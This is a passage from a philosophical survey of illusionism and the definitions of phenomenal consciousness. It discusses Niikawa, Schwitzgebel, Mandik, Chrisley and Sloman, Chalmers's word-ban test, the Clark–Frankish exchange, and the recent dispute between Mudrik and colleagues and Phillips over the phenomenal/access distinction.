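| Scientists should stop using the word | Some behaviourists | Many researchers, including some who deny that qualia exist |

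Balog accepts that experiences have only physical properties, but she thinks they have phenomenal character. She and Frankish agree that there is no consciousness if the word means something non-physical, and disagree if it means phenomenal character of any kind.

### Niikawa's six definitions

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, finds it odd that some philosophers doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists while others think this doubt ridiculous. Few philosophers doubt what most of their colleagues think nobody could reasonably doubt. No serious philosopher doubts that he or she is thinking, for example, and although many doubt that merely possible worlds really exist, nobody calls that doubt unreasonable. Either the two camps mean different things by "phenomenal consciousness", or they mean the same thing and disagree about whether there is a good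 reason to doubt that it exists.

To find out which, Niikawa examines six ways of defining the term. The standard one appeals to what it is like to be in a state. On an analysis by Daniel Stoljar, a state is phenomenally conscious if and only if it is part of the state's nature that the person feels some way by being in it. Someone who denied that headaches are like this would have to say that having a headache feels no different from losing a hair, which people don't feel at all. Niikawa thinks that even illusionists would not say this, so this definition leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The other five add something to it:

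- **Inner pointing.** A person attends to a headache and defines a term as referring to "this kind of experience". Similarly, a tourist who had never heard of koalas could point at one and name its kind the "hug devil". Niikawa sees no good reason to doubt that there is something to point at.
- **Thought experiments.** Zombies and Mary suggest that feelings differ from all physical and functional properties. If the definition requires that they really do differ, anyone attracted to physicalism has a good reason for doubt. If it requires only that they seem to differ, illusionists can agree, since this is the appearance they are trying to explain.
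- **Colour science.** If surfaces have no colours, phenomenal consciousness might be whatever contains them. Niikawa thinks this leaves no room for doubt, because it would be ridiculous to deny that people experience colours.
- **Theoretical claims.** The definition might require feelings to be ineffable, intrinsic or private. This leaves plenty of room for doubt, but many realists doubt it too and have no reason to accept it as a definition.
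- **Appearance and reality.** If it appears to someone that they feel something, then they do feel something, though they may be wrong about what. Whether anyone can reasonably doubt this depends, Niikawa thinks, on whether "feel" already implies something non-physical.

Only the last definition produces a real dispute about whether doubt is reasonable, and Niikawa traces that dispute to wording, since illusionists build non-physicality into the term "phenomenal consciousness" and their opponents do not. Niikawa still thinks the choice of definition matters. Illusionists can say that philosophers had reason to talk about "phenomenal" consciousness because of the zombie and Mary thought experiments, and that plain "consciousness" would do without them. Their opponents can say that the longer term usefully makes clear that they are not defining consciousness by what it does.

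This diagnosis partly explains why the two sides fail to understand each other, but it doesn't fit Frankish well. He denies that experiences have felt qualities "whether physical or non-physical". If his definition made those qualities non-physical, he would not have needed to deny the physical kind. The diagnosis doesn't fit Tartaglia either. He is an illusionist who rejects physicalism, so a conflict with physicalism can't be his reason for doubting phenomenal consciousness.

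Niikawa also finds agreement too easily in two cases. Frankish says illusionists can point inwardly, but take what they point at to be merely an intentional object, much as Macbeth could point towards a dagger that wasn't there. They would therefore deny that the pointing picks out a felt quality that anything has. This looks like a real disagreement, and stating it doesn't require the word "physical". The second case is the definition from colour science, which is ambiguous. It could mean that people experience colours, which everyone accepts, or that something in the mind has those colours, which many philosophers, including most intentionalists, deny.

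### Defining consciousness by examples

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), a blog post, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel grants that the term "phenomenal consciousness" sounds suspicious. It is technical and recent, which suggests that philosophers invented the concept and that it may not matter much in human life. *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* develops his answer and defines the term by examples. The positive examples are sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. The negative examples include the release of growth hormone, knowledge a person isn't currently thinking about, and intentions that remain in the background. They also include reactions to masked displays, which are pictures followed so quickly by another picture that people respond to them without reporting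 that they saw them.

Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness by example, as the most obvious feature, by the standards of everyday psychology, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. The definition doesn't mention privacy, certainty or anything non-physical. It also leaves people free to wonder whether unclear cases, such as simple animals, are conscious. It could still fail, for example if the positive examples had no important feature in common, but Schwitzgebel thinks this unlikely.

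Frankish accepts Schwitzgebel's definition and says that it picks out exactly what a theory of consciousness should explain, but he denies that it refutes him. Illusionists can agree that the positive examples share a feature. In their view, these states all have properties that people can detect by introspection and that dispose people to judge that the states have felt qualities. Frankish had challenged realists to describe phenomenal character in a way that physicalists could accept but illusionists could not. He thinks Schwitzgebel has instead described something that everyone can accept.

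The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks that phenomenal properties are physical, argues that pointing at examples gives realists more than this. If people learn words for feelings from examples that share a physical feature, the words refer to that feature, and it exists. Frankish replies that people can learn a word from examples and still come to associate a description with it. If they think of the shared feature as a simple, private quality and it isn't one, he argues, using the old word for it is misleading.

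A definition can also imply something that nobody notices at first. Someone who understands the expression *x*² − 2*x* + 2 can wonder whether its graph ever crosses the horizontal axis. But the expression equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1, so the graph cannot cross the axis. In the same way, a person might be able to wonder whether consciousness is physical even though the concept, fully analysed, rules this out. Many dualists and illusionists think the concept does rule it out. Schwitzgebel's examples leave open whether they are right. The examples give the two sides a common starting point, so they can disagree about the feature the examples share without disagreeing about whether people dream or feel afraid.

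### Whether "phenomenal" has a clear meaning

In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), Pete Mandik thinks the starting point is less clear than this. He doesn't want to assert that anything has phenomenal properties, but thinks denying it is no more informative. Philosophers explain "phenomenal" with words such as "qualitative", "feely" and "what it's like", then explain each of these by the others. Related everyday words don't help. People speak of feeling heat or a rough texture, but not of feeling the difference between seeing blue and seeing green. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but as far as Mandik knows, only philosophers turn this into "there is something it is like".

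Realists can try to escape the circle by telling people to look inward and saying they mean properties like *that*. Mandik thinks illusionists can't do this, because on their own view there are no such properties to point at. They could say they mean whatever realists are talking about, but different realists may be talking about different things. Mandik distinguishes this problem from William Robinson's, which is how a mind could come to represent a quality that nothing has. Explaining how a mental representation comes to be about cows and not horses is a different task from saying that it is about cows. Mandik thinks illusionists haven't done the second, simpler task for phenomenal properties.

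He therefore recommends qualia quietism, the view that "qualia" and related terms mean so little that it is uninformative to either affirm or deny that qualia exist. He answers "No comment" when asked whether people are under an illusion that they have qualia.

Frankish replies that people acquire the concept from a kind of language game. They think about how coffee smells, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, and hear that science has shown colours to be "in" us. They may then add that feelings are private or impossible to describe. The resulting concept may not be fully coherent, but it has enough content for people to deny that anything fits it, just as they understand "the largest whole number" well enough to deny that there is one. This reasonably answers the charge that the word is empty. But if the concept comes from so many sources, two people who drop different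 parts of it may both think they have kept what matters, which is roughly what Niikawa found.

Mandik's other objection concerns people who have never studied philosophy. He thinks that an illusion has to affect people systematically, as the Müller-Lyer lines and the Monty Hall problem do. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant may then switch doors. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. A man who wrongly believes that his keys are in his briefcase is mistaken, but not under an illusion. A common mistake, such as the belief that 1 is a prime number, is not an illusion just because many people make it.

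This is why Mandik thinks it matters that few people outside philosophy find their experience inexplicable. When he seems to see green, it doesn't also seem to him that his experience breaks the laws of nature. Frankish concedes that introspection alone doesn't produce the illusion and that people must first learn the language game. But he thinks many people do learn it, and that children invent some of the moves themselves. He adds that nobody falls for the Monty Hall problem without some grasp of probability. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish how many people would reach the philosopher's conclusion after learning the game, which only studies of ordinary people could show.

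Tom Clark, who runs an exchange with Frankish in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, looks for evidence of the ordinary concept in dictionaries. One dictionary defines a quality as what makes an elementary sensation "fundamentally unlike any other sensation". In *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, Clark adds that such definitions don't obviously involve any deep metaphysics. The definitions are good evidence that English speakers distinguish sensations by their qualities, but much weaker evidence that speakers think a description of the brain would leave those qualities out. Mandik could accept that people tell sensations apart and still ask what "phenomenal" adds.

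Finally, Frankish complains that quietism doesn't help anyone who is already puzzled. He compares Mandik to a psychiatrist in a Bob Newhart comedy sketch whose only advice to a patient is "Stop it!"

### Keeping qualia and changing the theory

Another response is to keep the word and correct people's beliefs about the thing. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, examine an inference that eliminativists seldom spell out:

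1. Nothing has all the properties that believers in qualia think are essential to qualia.
2. So there are no qualia.

Revisionists accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. Ancient people had a false theory of gold, but they were talking about the same metal as modern chemists. Likewise, qualia may exist but be quite unlike what philosophers have supposed.

One objection is that if "qualia" means properties with the four features on Dennett's list, a revisionist who describes something else has changed the subject. Chrisley and Sloman answer that people can replace a concept and still talk about the same thing. They suggest that "qualia" refers to whatever states cause and regulate people's use of the word. They think these are states of a virtual machine, a system we describe by how it handles information, as we describe a running program without mentioning the computer's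 circuits. People can detect only some of these states, and they misjudge the ones they detect.

But finding what causes people to talk about a thing doesn't always show that the thing exists. Weather balloons have caused some UFO reports, for example, without making those reports true. When the theory of gold changed, people still accepted that gold existed because many of their ordinary beliefs about it remained true, such as that it was yellow, heavy and valuable. Qualia seem to fall somewhere between gold and UFOs. On Chrisley and Sloman's theory, something still causes people to report their experiences as they do, but it isn't private or intrinsic. There is no rule for how many old beliefs must remain true for a thing to count as existing, so a revisionist and an eliminativist could agree about everything in the brain and still disagree about whether to say "qualia exist".

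The labels philosophers choose add to the confusion. Chrisley and Sloman think "illusionism" would suit revisionists better and "hallucinationism" would be a more accurate name for Frankish's view, because an illusion, unlike a hallucination, involves a real object. In discussing Derk Pereboom's qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis, they call him a clear example of a revisionist, whereas Frankish credits him with making illusionism respectable.

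Revisionism has an advantage in answering the objection that only a conscious subject can hallucinate. Suppose everyone agrees that a creature has qualia if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. An eliminativist then has to say that there is nothing it is like to be a person having the supposed hallucination. A revisionist can say that there is something it is like to be that person, who is wrong only about what qualia are. The advantage disappears if eliminativists reject the principle, as Chrisley and Sloman think some would.

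### Denying a thing and dropping a way of talking

According to Irvine and Sprevak, to have a real disagreement about whether something exists, the believer, the agnostic and the eliminativist must agree on what it would be like if it did. The eliminativist, they say, then has to show that it doesn't exist. Dennett describes the qualia he argues against, but many realists reject his description and so never get to his argument that nothing fits it.

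Irvine and Sprevak distinguish two kinds of eliminativism. Entity eliminativists deny that a thing exists, while discourse eliminativists say that scientists should stop talking about it. Discourse eliminativists need evidence that a way of talking harms research, for example by leading to disputes that nobody can settle. They also need a better way of doing the same work, since scientists rarely give up a vocabulary merely because it has faults.

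Illusionists have good reason to keep talking about feelings, since they want to explain why people believe in them. Frankish has suggested that scientists who keep phenomenal terms might have to redefine them to refer to quasi-phenomenal properties, the physical properties that people mistake for feelings. Irvine and Sprevak think this would be confusing and unnecessary. A psychologist who studies children's dreams can write about Santa Claus without redefining the name to refer to something real.

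They also try to repair Dennett's argument by replacing his description of qualia with examples, so that realists can't object that he is attacking something other than what they mean. Like Dennett, they use a story about surgery to argue that nobody could tell, by introspection or brain scans, whether someone's qualia have changed or only their memories. They then argue that if nobody could detect which quale a person has, qualia add nothing to a theory and should be dropped.

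They themselves see a weakness in this argument. Like the story of Chase and Sanborn, it concerns comparisons with the past and leaves open whether people can tell their present qualia apart. But nobody can dismiss it as an attack on a definition that realists don't hold.

### Banning the disputed words

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by asking whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about once they stop using the disputed word. Suppose a botanist and a cook argue about whether a tomato is a fruit. Without the word "fruit", the botanist says that a tomato grows from a flower and contains seeds, and the cook says that it belongs in a salad and not in a pudding. Each accepts what the other says, so they were arguing only about the word.

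A ban on the word "qualia" also has to cover "phenomenal", "qualitative", "feel" and "what it is like", because people could restate the old dispute using any of them. Suppose a weak illusionist thinks that an experience has phenomenal character when another part of the mind represents it in a certain way. Under the ban, she would say that there are sensory states, that other systems in the brain form a simplified picture of them, and that people therefore wrongly take them to be private and simple. Frankish, a strong illusionist, can agree with all of this. The two differ only about whether "phenomenal character" is a good name for what they have described, whereas a dualist disagrees with both about what exists.

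In his comments to Clark, Frankish predicts that physicalists who try to explain qualities will end up describing how the brain monitors its own processes, a view "pretty much indistinguishable from illusionism". He takes this as a reason for them to stop calling themselves realists, but they could equally take it as a reason for him to stop calling qualia illusory. When applied to these physicalists, his charge that weak illusionism is unstable is therefore partly a proposal about how to use words.

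The test gives a different result for Balog. Without using any of the banned words, she can say that when people attend to a pain, the pain itself is part of their thought about it, and that this thought gets something right about the pain that no description of nerve cells conveys. Frankish thinks introspection leads people to attribute to their pain a kind of property that nothing has. Balog and Frankish are both physicalists, but they still disagree about how accurate introspection is.

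However, failure to restate a dispute is good evidence that it is merely verbal only when other words should be able to express it. If we banned "exists", "is real", "there is" and every other phrase with the same meaning, a theist and an atheist would struggle to state their disagreement, but they would still have one. A realist might say that "feel" is a basic word in the same way, and that banning it removes the only means of expressing what illusionists leave out. The realist can defend their position this way, but an opponent who doesn't understand the basic word will not learn much from the defense.

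### The exchange between Clark and Frankish

Clark began the exchange in *Are Feels Real?* (2022) by arguing that illusionists aren't entitled to talk about how experiences feel. He thinks it is contradictory to say that pain feels a certain way but has no qualitative character. Frankish had written that people have a sense that each experience has "an indefinable but distinctive character", and Clark took this as an admission that experiences have such characters. Frankish replied that he had meant only that people are disposed to believe this. Clark accepted the correction, so that part of the dispute was a misunderstanding.

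Much of the remaining dispute concerns the word "quality". Clark uses it for whatever makes seeing red different from seeing blue, and says its nature is an open question. Frankish uses it for something simple and purely qualitative, over and above the physical properties of objects and people's reactions to them. He is still willing to talk about colours, which he takes to be physical properties of surfaces and lights, and about what experiences are like, which he takes to mean how things affect people psychologically. If both stopped using "quality", they could agree that seeing red differs from seeing blue, that people can tell the difference, and that nobody can yet fully explain how.

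One of the three remaining disagreements is about privacy. Clark thinks that no examination of another person's brain would reveal the painfulness of that person's pain. Frankish thinks an examination would reveal it if the observer could take in the whole pattern of reactions. He says that looking for a feel beyond those reactions is like looking for a university separate from all its buildings. This isn't a dispute about words, because they disagree about whether even a perfect set of observations would leave something out.

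Another dispute concerns what happens in a person before any judgement. Clark holds that experience represents the world in a special format, and that beliefs about experience come later. He takes Frankish to think that only beliefs and judgements occur, which is not quite Frankish's view. Frankish allows that introspection may produce something like a perception of the brain's own activity, on which the judgements then depend, but he denies that this state has the quality it represents.

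The remaining disagreement is about after-images and dreams. Clark observes that nothing outside the person has the colours that appear in these cases, and concludes that the colours must be properties of the mind or brain. This inference relies on something like the Phenomenal Principle, which illusionists reject. Clark's own theory doesn't clearly need the inference, because he thinks qualities are representational contents with no location. Frankish accepts that qualities are real only as contents, in the way that ghosts are. Clark has to show that the content of an experience involves more than this, and his evidence is that red and blue look different. Frankish can accept this evidence and say that a difference in what the two states represent is enough to explain it.

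The disagreement that remains after the ban is about whether anything has the properties that introspection represents experiences as having, at least roughly as it represents them. Realists say that something does, while illusionists say that nothing does and that introspection only represents these properties. The question doesn't assume that the properties are non-physical, so Balog and Chalmers can give the same answer. It does assume that introspection represents something definite enough to be true or false, which Mandik doubts. Because introspection can be more or less accurate, either answer is acceptable in borderline cases, and the dispute between weak and strong illusionists is often one of these.

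### Phenomenal and access consciousness in current science

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with a distinction that Ned Block made famous in 1995. Block defines phenomenal consciousness as what it is like to be in a state. He calls a state access conscious if the person can use its content to reason, guide actions and report. He thinks a state can be phenomenally conscious without being access conscious, so someone might experience more than they could report.

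*On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) traces a major division in the field to this distinction. Sensory theories hold that the right kind of processing in the brain's sensory areas is enough for consciousness. Cognitive theories require other systems, often including areas at the front of the brain, to use the information. Recent experiments partly support both sides. When people don't have to report what they see, activity in the prefrontal cortex falls substantially, as sensory theorists expected, but most studies still find some activity there linked to conscious seeing. One sensory theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain will last as long as the experience does, and one cognitive theory predicts brief bursts further forward when the experience changes. Experimenters have found support for both predictions, although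 the bursts occurred mostly when a picture appeared and less often when it vanished.

Mudrik and colleagues propose that phenomenal content and access are two conditions for a state to be conscious, not two types of consciousness, so a state that meets only one is unconscious. For example, an AI system with access to its own internal states would not be conscious if those states had no phenomenal content. Sensory and cognitive theories could then fit together, much as the theory of three cone types and the theory of opponent colours turned out to describe two stages of colour vision. Mudrik and colleagues say this is more than a change of wording, because it affects what a complete theory of consciousness has to explain.

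Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, replied in 2026 that Block can easily restate his distinction in terms of conditions. One condition is that being in a state is like something for the person, and the other is that the state's content is available for reasoning and report. Block claims that a state could meet one and not the other. Mudrik and colleagues agree that the two concepts differ, so Phillips can't see what Block is supposed to have confused. He calls their proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because it makes access necessary for consciousness by definition, and sensory theorists deny that access is necessary.

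Chalmers's test supports Phillips. Researchers can still ask, without using the word "conscious", whether it is ever like anything to be in a sensory state whose content the person can't use or report. Mudrik and colleagues don't call such a state conscious, but this doesn't show whether any exist. If everyone adopted their terminology, researchers would need a new name for states that are like something for the person but whose content the person can't use or report, even if only to say that there are none. The proposal may still be useful as a plan for research, since scientists can study how the brain organises sensory content and makes it available without first settling what to call the result.

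In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips doubts that better experiments will be enough to settle disputes about consciousness. Some researchers conclude that people with blindsight perceive unconsciously, because they guess accurately about things they say they don't see. Others, including Phillips, think these people have faint experiences but are cautious about saying that they see anything. More careful measurements can show how well someone guesses and how cautious they are, but both sides can explain the same measurements. They disagree about how such measurements relate to consciousness.

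An illusionist might expect this. If an experience is only what the brain represents and how the person reacts, then once scientists know which information reaches which systems, there is no further fact about whether an unreported state felt like anything. Block and his opponents assume there is such a fact and disagree about what it is.
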